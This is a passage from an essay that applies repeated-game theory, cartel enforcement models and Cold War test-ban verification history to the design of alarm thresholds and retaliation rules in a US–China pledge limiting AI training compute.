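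To find the largest safe *g*, suppose that errors are rare and that B breaches the pledge once and then complies again. In the round of the breach, B gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*. If A retaliates, B gets 0 instead of 3, so B's expected loss is 3(1 − *g*). B doesn't benefit from the breach as long as this loss is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third.

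B could also breach the pledge in every round. It would then get 5 whenever A forgave it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This exceeds 3 only if *g* is above one half, so a limit of one third deters constant cheating as well.

If both players use the generous rule, cooperation settles at:

*p* = (*e* + (1 − *e*)*g*) / (2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*g*)

Forgiving one in three perceived defections raises long-run cooperation from 50% to about 98% when the error rate is 1%, and to about 92% when it is 5%.

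However, errors also reduce how much forgiveness is safe. A breach may go unnoticed, and a compliant player may suffer retaliation anyway, so keeping the pledge brings less benefit. When the calculation for a single breach includes errors, the limit on forgiveness becomes (1 − 5*e*)/(3 − 5*e*).

| Error rate | Cooperation when forgiving one alarm in three | Largest safe share of alarms to forgive | Cooperation at that share |
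|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 32% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | 27% | 89% |
| 16% | 80% | 9% | 62% |

Generosity works very well when the evidence is good but poorly when errors are common. At an error rate of 20%, A cannot safely forgive any alarms. B's impatience also lowers the share A can safely forgive. If B values the next round at only 0.75 times the current one, A can safely forgive at most one alarm in nine, even if neither side ever makes an error.

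Random forgiveness would also be hard to defend in public. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) notes that random factors are unpopular in policymaking. A president would struggle to justify to Congress letting chance decide whether to answer an apparent Chinese breach. But if A instead forgave every third alarm, B would know when it could cheat.

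### Waiting for a second alarm

Under tit-for-two-tats, which uses no randomness, a player retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row. If the error rate is 5% and errors are independent, a compliant rival has a 1 in 400 chance of appearing to defect in both rounds of any given consecutive pair.

A rival that knows a player is using tit-for-two-tats can breach the pledge every other round and never face retaliation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the rival alternates between 5 and 3 points, an average of 4 per round, while the tolerant player alternates between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. A rival can also exploit the rule without planning to. Yi and colleagues describe a repeating four-round sequence in which the player using tit-for-two-tats gets 6 points per cycle, while an opponent that changes its move after a bad result gets 11.

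The rule also protects less against false alarms if errors persist. If A mistakes B's busy chatbot for a training run in March, it may well make the same mistake in June, because the chatbot is still busy and A's officials have already formed an opinion. If a misreading has an even chance of recurring in the next review, a 5% error rate produces two in a row once in 40 times, instead of the once in 400 expected if errors were independent. Waiting for a second alarm therefore helps mainly when that alarm comes from new evidence.

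### Why contrition doesn't fix a misreading

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. Suppose A accidentally exceeds the compute limit in review 1. In review 2, B retaliates while A complies. In review 3, A doesn't retaliate in turn because it knows its own violation provoked B. B also returns to compliance because it saw A comply in review 2, and the echo ends.

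This works only because A knows that it made a mistake. In an execution error, both sides can see the breach, and the offender knows it was accidental. In a perception error, A wrongly believes that B defected, so it punishes B and sees no reason to be contrite. B sees this as an unprovoked defection and punishes A in turn. Neither regards itself as the offender, so they keep retaliating as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat.

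Some of the best-known results on noise concern execution errors. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) defines noise as random errors in implementing a choice. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) describes perception errors as the most stringent case for repeated games. In its model, each player sees only a private signal of the other's move, so the two can record the same round differently. This is usually the case in an AI pledge, where A's analysts may infer a forbidden training run from power data that B has never seen.

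Yi and colleagues propose another remedy for accidental breaches. After its own mistake, a player temporarily does the opposite of whatever the rival did last. Two players using this rule are cooperating again three rounds after the mistake, and a rival can't repeatedly exploit it. Yi and colleagues argue that the rule also survives perception errors, provided these are much rarer than accidental breaches, because after a perception error the players may need another accidental move to get back to cooperation. That takes about 1/*e* rounds, where *e* is now the accident rate. With quarterly reviews and a 1% accident rate, that could take 25 years.

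### Changing course after a bad result

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 points and changes its move if it got 1 or 0, regardless of who started the dispute. If A misreads B's restraint as a breach, A thinks it got 0 and starts training in the next round. A then gets 5 and B gets 0, so A continues and B starts training too. Both now get 1, so both stop training and cooperation resumes.

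This rule can therefore repair a perception error. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, name it alongside generous tit-for-tat as robust to many kinds of opponent when there is noise. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a rival that always defects. That rival averages 3 points a round, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation, while the player using the rule averages half a point.

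Under Axelrod's payoffs, the rule also fails to penalize a single breach by a rival that otherwise follows it. The breach earns the rival 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation at 3 points each. If the rival values the present even slightly more than the future, it gains by cheating. Governments would also find the rule hard to accept, because both would have to resume restraint immediately after seeing the other side break the pledge.

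The table compares the rules when both players use the same one and the only errors are independent misreadings.

| Rule | Cooperation at 1% error | At 5% | At 16% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% | False alarms echo |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% | Repairs only accidents that the offender recognises |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one alarm in three | 98% | 92% | 80% | Invites cheating when errors are common |
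| Tit-for-two-tats | Over 99% | Over 99% | About 96% | A rival can cheat every other round |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 86% | 66% | A rival can cheat in every round |

Tit-for-two-tats looks best in this comparison because no party is trying to exploit it. A party that doubts its rival's honesty would need to give the last column more weight.

### Tournaments with errors

When Donninger reran Axelrod's tournament with errors in the 1980s, tit-for-tat lost its first place. It also performed rather poorly in a new tournament with noise that Bendor, Kramer and Stout held in 1991. The effective programs in that tournament were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

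Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. Contrite tit-for-tat's advantage probably wouldn't carry over to a pledge in which most errors are misreadings.

Knight and colleagues ran the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip between cooperation and defection. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, and Borufsen's program fell to tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than average, and programs that cooperated less than their opponents generally did better.

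This last result seems to conflict with the 1991 tournament's evidence for generosity. The results may differ because the entrants did, since a program's score depends on its opponents. Knight and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is somewhat unfair, because many of the original programmers would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

The old programs did relatively better in a larger field, when Knight and colleagues combined them with 209 newer ones. The best old entry came 16th without errors, 5th with 1% errors and 3rd with 5% errors. Some of the more complicated designs from Axelrod's tournament seem to have included useful protection against errors, although that tournament had none.

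### What people do when moves can go wrong

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested people instead of programs. The study recruited 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory and paired them anonymously by computer. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8, so a pairing lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session.

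In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8. These were execution errors, because both players saw the move that took effect. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a player who saw a defection couldn't tell whether the partner had meant it, much as a government can't tell whether an alarm reflects a real breach.

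When the partner gained only 3 units from cooperation, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. With larger gains, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate in sessions with the largest gain:

| Error rate | Overall cooperation | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Estimated share using tit-for-tat |
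|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 14% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 4% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 7% |

People became much more patient when they knew errors were possible. Many said they had excused a partner's first defection because they assumed it was a mistake. At an error rate of 1/16, an estimated 24% used tit-for-two-tats and 42% waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. The researchers found no evidence that anyone used win-stay lose-shift in the main sessions, even those where it was an equilibrium.

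Patience also raised expected payoffs slightly. In the sessions with the largest gain and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats had the highest expected payoff of the strategies people used, at 29.7 units per pairing, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for always defecting.

An estimated 23% of players in these sessions nevertheless always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players expected everyone else to defect and rarely tried cooperating, so they didn't learn that cooperating earned more. A government that never tests whether a rival will cooperate could likewise go on wrongly expecting it to defect.

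The payoffs are also a reason for some caution about leniency. Defecting first and then switching to tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. Nobody seems to have tried this, but a state with full-time staff looking for ways around a pledge might. The experiment appears reliable. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, published by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

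### Where the model fits rival states poorly

A pledge between states may last for only a few rounds. Games in Axelrod's second tournament averaged 151 moves, which would be nearly 38 years of quarterly reviews. Over three years of such reviews, two honest parties have a 79% chance of never misreading each other if the error rate is 1%, but less than a 2% chance if it is 16%. The long-run fall to one half therefore exaggerates the danger to a short pledge with good evidence.

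A short future also makes cheating more attractive, and errors add to this effect. Once a pledge is under way, the threat of tit-for-tat deters a single breach only if the weight on the next round, *w*, satisfies:

*w* ≥ (2 − *e*) / (3(1 − 2*e*))

For tit-for-tat to deter a breach, *w* must be at least 0.67 without errors, 0.72 at a 5% error rate, and 0.90 at 16%. At the *w* of 0.75 used earlier, it deters a breach only if the error rate is below about 7%.

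*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) reports a similar relationship for strategies that let one player control the other's average payoff. With the payoffs in the paper's example, such a strategy requires a weight on the future of at least one third when there are no errors. Under the paper's formula, this minimum rises to 0.56 when each player misreads the other 20% of the time, and no such strategy exists once the misreading rate reaches one third.

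Knight and colleagues cite findings from past tournaments that players should retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise. An AI pledge may be both short and noisy, in which case these recommendations conflict.

The two sides may also have different payoffs. How much one side can safely forgive depends on what its rival gains by cheating, which it has to guess. When errors are rare, the limit on forgiveness is one third if a breach is worth 5 points to B, one sixth if it is worth 5.5, and zero if it is worth 6. A developer that is behind might gain more from a secret training run than the leader would, so the leader could safely forgive less than its rival could. Each might then see the other's policy as unfair.

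A single breach could also decide the race. In the standard game, a player who loses 3 points in one round can earn 3 again in the next. Suppose instead that each breach A overlooks has a 10% chance of ending the game and leaving A with nothing afterwards. If A values each round at 0.95 times the one before, future cooperation is worth 57 points to it. A then loses another 5.7 points on average by overlooking the breach, nearly twice the 3 points it loses immediately. This makes forgiveness more dangerous, but it also makes mistaken retaliation more dangerous, because A's own unjustified training run could decide the race.

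Finally, a developer cannot simply undo a training run in the next round. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasts through more than three quarterly reviews. If A trains a model in retaliation and then returns to compliance, it still has the model. B may not believe A is cooperating again unless A also agrees not to use it.

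## Choosing the alarm level and the length of retaliation

Under tit-for-tat, a party retaliates for one round after every perceived breach. The parties to a pledge could instead agree beforehand how strong the evidence of a breach must be before they retaliate, and how many rounds the retaliation should last. Economists developed much of the theory for making this choice by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high.

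### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls if a member overproduces, but also if customers happen to buy less. The members agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

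A member that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so nobody cheats. Price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls by itself.

Each firm in the cartel can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price, but they fight the price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, they could overproduce without risk, and restraint would no longer be in each firm's interest. Once the price war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

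The cartel's members could still agree to call off the price war, since they would all be better off. An AI pledge has the same weakness. After an alarm, Washington and Beijing might both prefer to overlook it, and if each expects this, the threat of retaliation won't deter either of them. Retaliation also does more harm under an AI pledge than in a cartel, because a price war benefits customers, while retaliation under the pledge means that both sides train models they had agreed were too dangerous.

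### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel had switched between cooperation and competition. He rejected the alternative hypothesis that changes in costs and demand alone explained the movements in prices and quantities.

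Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) report in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* that he estimated the railroads cooperated in 246 of 328 weeks. Press reports from the time suggest only 203. When they re-estimated his price equation, rates were about 87% higher in cooperative weeks than in other weeks, other things equal, or 44% higher using the press reports.

Green and Porter give an example with roughly the same parameters as the railway estimates. In each week of cooperation, there is a 2.5% chance that a ten-week price war starts. Although nobody ever cheats, the cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them.

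In the railway data, Mariuzzo and Walsh found some evidence that the price wars followed surprises in the New York grain market, which they measured by comparing futures prices with later actual prices. Unusual market shares, which might have pointed to a cheating railroad, did not explain the price wars. Nor did the predictable yearly cycle in demand as ice closed and reopened the Great Lakes. Parties to an AI pledge could likewise allow for predictable changes, such as a busy season for a chatbot, before treating a power reading as suspicious.

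This is one cartel, and in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) found only "some support" for the theory in its records. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied a bromine cartel's documents and found that its price wars had several causes, including difficulty in monitoring compliance.

### The shortest retaliation that deters cheating

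A small model shows how the alarm and the retaliation depend on each other. A and B have Axelrod's payoffs: 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both train, and 5 for a party that trains while the other holds back. After each round, an inspector publicly announces whether there is an alarm. The probability of an alarm is *p* if both complied and *q* if one cheated. After an alarm, both sides train for *T* rounds and then resume the pledge. The weight on the next round is *d* (*w* in the earlier examples).

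Let *V* be the average value of the pledge per round, including the cost of future retaliation. Retaliation deters cheating if:

2(1 − *d*) ≤ *d*(*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*ᵀ)(*V* − 1)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, 5 − 3 = 2, spread over all future rounds. On the right, *q* − *p* is the amount by which cheating raises the chance of an alarm, and (1 − *d*ᵀ)(*V* − 1) is what *T* rounds of retaliation cost. The extra *d* is there because retaliation starts one round later. *V* itself depends on how often false alarms occur:

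*V* = 1 + 2(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *dp*(1 − *d*ᵀ))

Substituting this into the first condition gives a simpler one:

1 − *d* ≤ *d*(1 − *d*ᵀ)(*q* − 2*p*)

If the inspector never errs and retaliation is permanent, this becomes the earlier condition that *d* must be at least 1/2. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) states that condition in general form.

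Now suppose *d* is 0.9, *p* is 5% and *q* is 50%. Three rounds of retaliation would lower the cheater's payoff by about 4.3 points in present value. Cheating makes retaliation 45 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss is 1.96 points, slightly less than the gain of 2. Four rounds raise the expected loss to 2.4, which is enough to deter cheating.

This deterrent also hurts honest parties. In the long run, they spend *Tp*/(1 + *Tp*) of rounds retaliating, or one sixth in this case. The table shows the effects of more false alarms or less patient parties, with *q* fixed at 50%.

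| Weight on the next round | False alarms per round | Shortest retaliation that deters | Share of rounds in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 4 rounds | 17% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 8 rounds | 55% |
| 0.9 | 20% | None | – |
| 0.75 | 5% | 7 rounds | 26% |
| 0.75 | 15% | None | – |

False alarms start undeserved retaliation and lower the value of the pledge, so a cheat has less to lose. At a false alarm rate of 15%, honest parties spend more than half their time in retaliation and average 1.9 points a round, compared with 3 for unbroken restraint. With these payoffs, no amount of patience is enough to deter cheating unless the inspector is more than twice as likely to raise an alarm about a cheat as about honest parties.

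Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a more general limit on how strong incentives can be, which depends on how much the players value the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary during normal play. More frequent reviews would therefore not necessarily help, because the next review would carry more weight but each review would be based on less evidence.

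The parties could also make the pledge less strict. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best if its members give up some profit in normal periods, because a smaller temptation to cheat takes less punishment to deter. Suppose a looser compute limit lowers the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 2.7 and the payoff from cheating from 5 to 3.7. At a false alarm rate of 15%, three rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. The parties average 2.2 points a round, more than the 1.9 they would get from the stricter limit.

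### Stronger evidence and longer retaliation

The parties can also move the alarm level. Let the inspector use the bell-curve suspicion score from the earlier example. With *d* at 0.9, the model gives these results:

| Alarm above | Alarm if both comply | Alarm if one cheats | Shortest retaliation that deters | Share of rounds in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 31% | 93% | 5 rounds | 61% |
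| 60 | 16% | 84% | 3 rounds | 32% |
| 65 | 7% | 69% | 3 rounds | 17% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | 3 rounds | 6% |
| 75 | 0.6% | 31% | 5 rounds | 3% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 16% | 12 rounds | 1.6% |
| 85 | 0.02% | 7% | None | – |

Honest parties do best at an alarm level of 80, where they retaliate rarely but for a long time, even though five breaches in six would go unnoticed. This agrees with a general result in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986). Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that severe punishment for a narrow range of alarm signals distinguishes good from bad behaviour better than mild punishment for a wide range. The best arrangement uses only two modes, full cooperation and the harshest punishment that the players would carry out.

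Ignoring some alarms at random, as generous tit-for-tat does, doesn't have this benefit in this model. If the parties forgave half of all alarms in the earlier example, the remaining retaliations would have to last eight rounds instead of four, and honest parties would still spend a sixth of their time retaliating. A higher alarm level helps because it removes more false alarms than correct ones.

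The advantage of a very high alarm level depends on extreme scores being as rare as the bell curve implies. Suppose a faulty sensor or a forged document produces an extreme score in 2% of reviews, whatever the parties do. At a level of 80, retaliation must then last 18 rounds and takes up 28% of the time. A level of 70 would be better, because retaliation would last three rounds and take up 11% of the time. Negotiators can estimate ordinary measurement error by testing their instruments, but they will have little data on rare failures. They should therefore be cautious about combining a very high alarm level with very long retaliation.

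### Holding back only the suspect

In Green and Porter's cartel, a low price doesn't reveal who overproduced, and the members can't punish one firm alone. An alarm in an AI pledge usually concerns one party's data centres, so the parties know whom to suspect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that if public signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's, the players can transfer value from the suspect to the other side instead of both suffering. Very patient players can then come close to full cooperation despite the noise.

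With Axelrod's payoffs, a round in which both parties train lowers their combined score from 6 to 2. If the suspect holds back while the other side trains, the combined score falls only to 5. A payment or a transfer of chips might barely lower it.

But an innocent suspect would have to accept this penalty, and would do so only if refusing led to something worse. The other side would profit from every alarm, so it could not be the one to decide when an alarm occurs.

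### When each side has its own evidence

All these results assume that both parties see the same alarm. Green and Porter state this condition explicitly, because firms can coordinate only if they all know whether they are supposed to be cooperating or competing. In an AI pledge, A may rely on intercepted messages and B on satellite images, and both may be unwilling to share their evidence.

If each party has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a round, and the errors are independent, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of them sees an alarm and a 0.25% chance that both do. So in 97% of the rounds with a false alarm, one party (A) starts to retaliate while the other (B) knows of no reason for it. B cannot tell whether A is punishing an imagined breach or has started cheating. B also doesn't know how many rounds the retaliation will last, so it cannot recognise when A means to resume the pledge.

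Private evidence also weakens A's reason to retaliate. If A believes B keeps the pledge, A will conclude that an alarm is probably false. Under public monitoring, A retaliates anyway, because B has seen the same alarm and will train in the next round too. Under private monitoring, B hasn't seen the alarm and won't train, so retaliating would start a conflict that A could avoid by ignoring the alarm. But if A always ignores alarms, B can cheat without facing retaliation.

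Mamiya and colleagues distinguish errors that one player makes alone from errors that both make at once. If only one player errs after both have complied, only that player sees an alarm. If both err, each wrongly blames the other, but both start retaliating in the same round and can resume the pledge together. Two governments could therefore gain from using the same instruments, even ones no more accurate than their own. They could also exchange their findings, though each would have some reason to conceal an alarm it thought false, or to invent one if it wanted to leave the pledge. A shared inspection body that announced one result to both would avoid some of this misreporting.

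People in a laboratory coped with private signals better than this reasoning might suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under three conditions with the same payoff structure. Participants saw past moves perfectly, saw a noisy public signal, or saw noisy private signals.

Participants sustained cooperation in all three conditions. With noisy signals, they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage from noise. This is good evidence that cooperation is possible with private signals, though a government might exploit a lenient partner more systematically than these participants did.

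### Deliberately imperfect enforcement

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied similar ideas to states. Their book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) examines how states try to slow an arms race through their own restraint and retaliation when each is unsure what the other has built and what it wants. Like the cartel's members, each state has to respond to signals that may be wrong.

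In *Optimal Imperfection?*, Downs and Rocke argue that weak enforcement can be a sensible design. One of their cases is GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. They explain its weak enforcement partly as a way of coping with domestic interest groups, whose demands for protection from imports are intermittent and hard to predict. According to the publisher's summary, Downs and Rocke focus less on the errors that uncertainty causes than on how states design institutions when they know errors are possible.

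The model gives a rough idea of why this might work. Suppose that in a rare emergency, such as a war scare, a government would gain 8 points by training, instead of the usual 2. With *d* at 0.9, *p* at 5% and *q* at 50%, a cheat would lose only about 5.6 points on average even under permanent retaliation, so no penalty in this model would stop the breach. Permanent retaliation would end the pledge after one emergency, whereas the parties could return to it after four rounds of retaliation.

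Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* likewise treats flexibility in trade agreements as a rational response to uncertainty. An AI pledge could include an escape clause that lets a party suspend its promise in an emergency if it gives notice. Using the clause would have to carry a penalty, such as allowing the rival the same extra compute, or each party would claim an emergency whenever it wanted to train.

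This argument is more convincing for tariffs than for AI. A government can remove an emergency tariff a year later and restore most of the earlier trade, but if it uses an emergency to train a much better model, it can't restore its rival's position afterward.

### When one breach decides the race

Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, so firms can always resume cooperation from the same position after a price war. Suppose instead that an undetected breach gives B a permanent lead worth 5 points a round, while a detected one leads to permanent retaliation and 1 point a round. If *q* is 50% and *d* is 0.9, B's average payoff from cheating is:

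0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 3.2

B would get at most 3 by keeping the pledge, so it cheats. A cannot fix this by retaliating for longer, since the retaliation is already permanent and reaches B only if the inspector detects the breach. Even with no false alarms, B would keep the pledge only if the inspector detected at least 56% of breaches before they produced a lead.

A breach that gives only a temporary lead is easier to deter. With no false alarms and a detection rate of 50%, permanent retaliation deters a breach whose advantage lasts up to 14 further rounds, or three and a half years of quarterly reviews. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it deters only breaches whose advantage lasts up to three rounds, or nine months, because B expects the pledge to collapse soon anyway. The estimates of catch-up progress suggest that followers might match a leader within months or need a few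 years, so a real lead could be shorter or longer than the nine-month limit.

Longer training runs give the inspector more chances to detect a breach. The earlier example of a 10²⁷ FLOP run on 100,000 chips spans three quarterly reviews. If each review independently has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the chance of detecting it before the run ends is 88%. With 300,000 chips, the run takes about 97 days and spans only one review, so the chance falls to 50%. The parties should therefore set the interval between reviews according to the fastest run that either could carry out, and shorten it as their fleets grow.

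The advice about alarm levels also reverses when a breach is irreversible. At a level of 80 on the suspicion score, the inspector misses 84% of breaches, which is tolerable only if later retaliation can offset the cheat's gain. If one breach could decide the race, the parties need a level nearer 60, where the inspector detects 84% of breaches but also raises a false alarm in 16% of honest reviews. Answering each of those false alarms with a training run would soon destroy the pledge. The parties should instead respond to an alarm at that level with a measure that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as an immediate inspection or a temporary halt at the suspected site, and retaliate only on stronger evidence.

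## Arms agreements damaged by suspected cheating

The United States has responded to suspected North Korean cheating both by inspecting and retaliating. In 1999 it suspected that a tunnel hid a nuclear reactor, and it negotiated a visit by American experts. They found the tunnel empty, and the two countries' agreement survived. In 2002 the United States suspected a secret programme to enrich uranium, and it cut off the fuel oil it was supplying under the agreement, which collapsed within months. Suspicion has damaged several other arms agreements, and in some of those cases the accuser was right.

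### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. MIRI cites it as a precedent for compute limits. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they observed the limit from 1976. Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the treaty tolerates one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says people called this the "whoops" clause.

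Each side measured the other's tests from a distance with seismometers. American analysts measured the first waves to arrive, called P waves, and used a formula to convert their strength into a yield. They had derived the formula from explosions of known size, mainly in Nevada.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves well, so a Soviet bomb looked larger from abroad than an American bomb of the same size. American scientists had an early warning of this problem in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska. The rock there also absorbs less energy, and the formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

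Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the bias at 0.35 to 0.45 units of seismic magnitude, depending on the Soviet site. This is a large error because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. For big explosions in Nevada, they give the formula:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows how the estimated yield of such a test depends on the correction.

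| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American correction from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for the Kazakh site | 173 kilotons |

When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed correcting, but they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh write that the government never explained this choice. According to van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers wanted to be fairly sure they weren't underestimating Soviet explosions. This reduced the risk of missing a breach but meant accepting more false alarms.

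The Soviet Union also tested close to the limit, which made false alarms more likely. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found a cluster of Soviet tests around 138 kilotons, and American tests clustered near the limit too. Washington claimed that 95% of its estimates fell within a factor of two of the true yield. At that accuracy, a 138-kiloton test would appear to break the limit about 41% of the time with a correction of 0.45, and about 96% of the time with the official correction.

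From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, disagreed in 1988. In the *Executive Summary* of its study of seismic verification, it reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central yield estimates above the limit. The same methods put roughly as many American tests above it. The agency concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

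Some American officials treated their own uncertainty as evidence of Soviet cheating. In June 1988 the director of the government's arms control agency justified calling a Soviet violation likely by telling Congress that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Defense Department witnesses had warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600. A country that cheated therefore could not count on measurement error to hide the violation.

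Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct site once both had ratified it. Analysts could then use these yields to correct their formulas and reduce the error. The Senate withheld its approval partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The delay held back data that could have resolved its doubts, and the countries did not exchange yields until June 1988.

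### Measuring each other's explosions

Later that summer the two governments tried out their instruments on each other's bombs. The project grew out of talks in Geneva in 1987 between specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from both countries attended the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second, in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

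Washington wanted both sides to adopt a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can change a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a violation. Distant Soviet seismometers, a method American officials had called unreliable, measured it at 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the United States' own measurement showed it had cheated.

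At the Soviet explosion, American and Soviet teams using the on-site method measured 115 and 122 kilotons, according to a press report that Sykes cites. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves recorded far away. With a suitable correction for the rock, seismology could evidently measure yield about as well as the on-site method. President Reagan instead called the experiments proof that CORRTEX was effective and asked Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

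In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations likely, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. Sykes later estimated that five Soviet tests between 1976 and 1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. Given the remaining error in these estimates, he considered all five tests consistent with compliance, but he could not rule out overshoots of 10% or less. The large breaches Washington had suspected almost certainly did not happen.

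Some of DeepSeek's critics may have made a similar mistake when they inferred from the quality of its model that the training run was huge. Two developers could reduce such errors with a version of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each lets the other measure a training run whose size an auditor has confirmed, and both use the results to correct their estimates.

### Soviet fears of a secret American germ programme

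The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Many Soviet officials didn't believe this, and American intelligence operations may be partly to blame.

In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a covert American operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine programme of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that they call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their programme.

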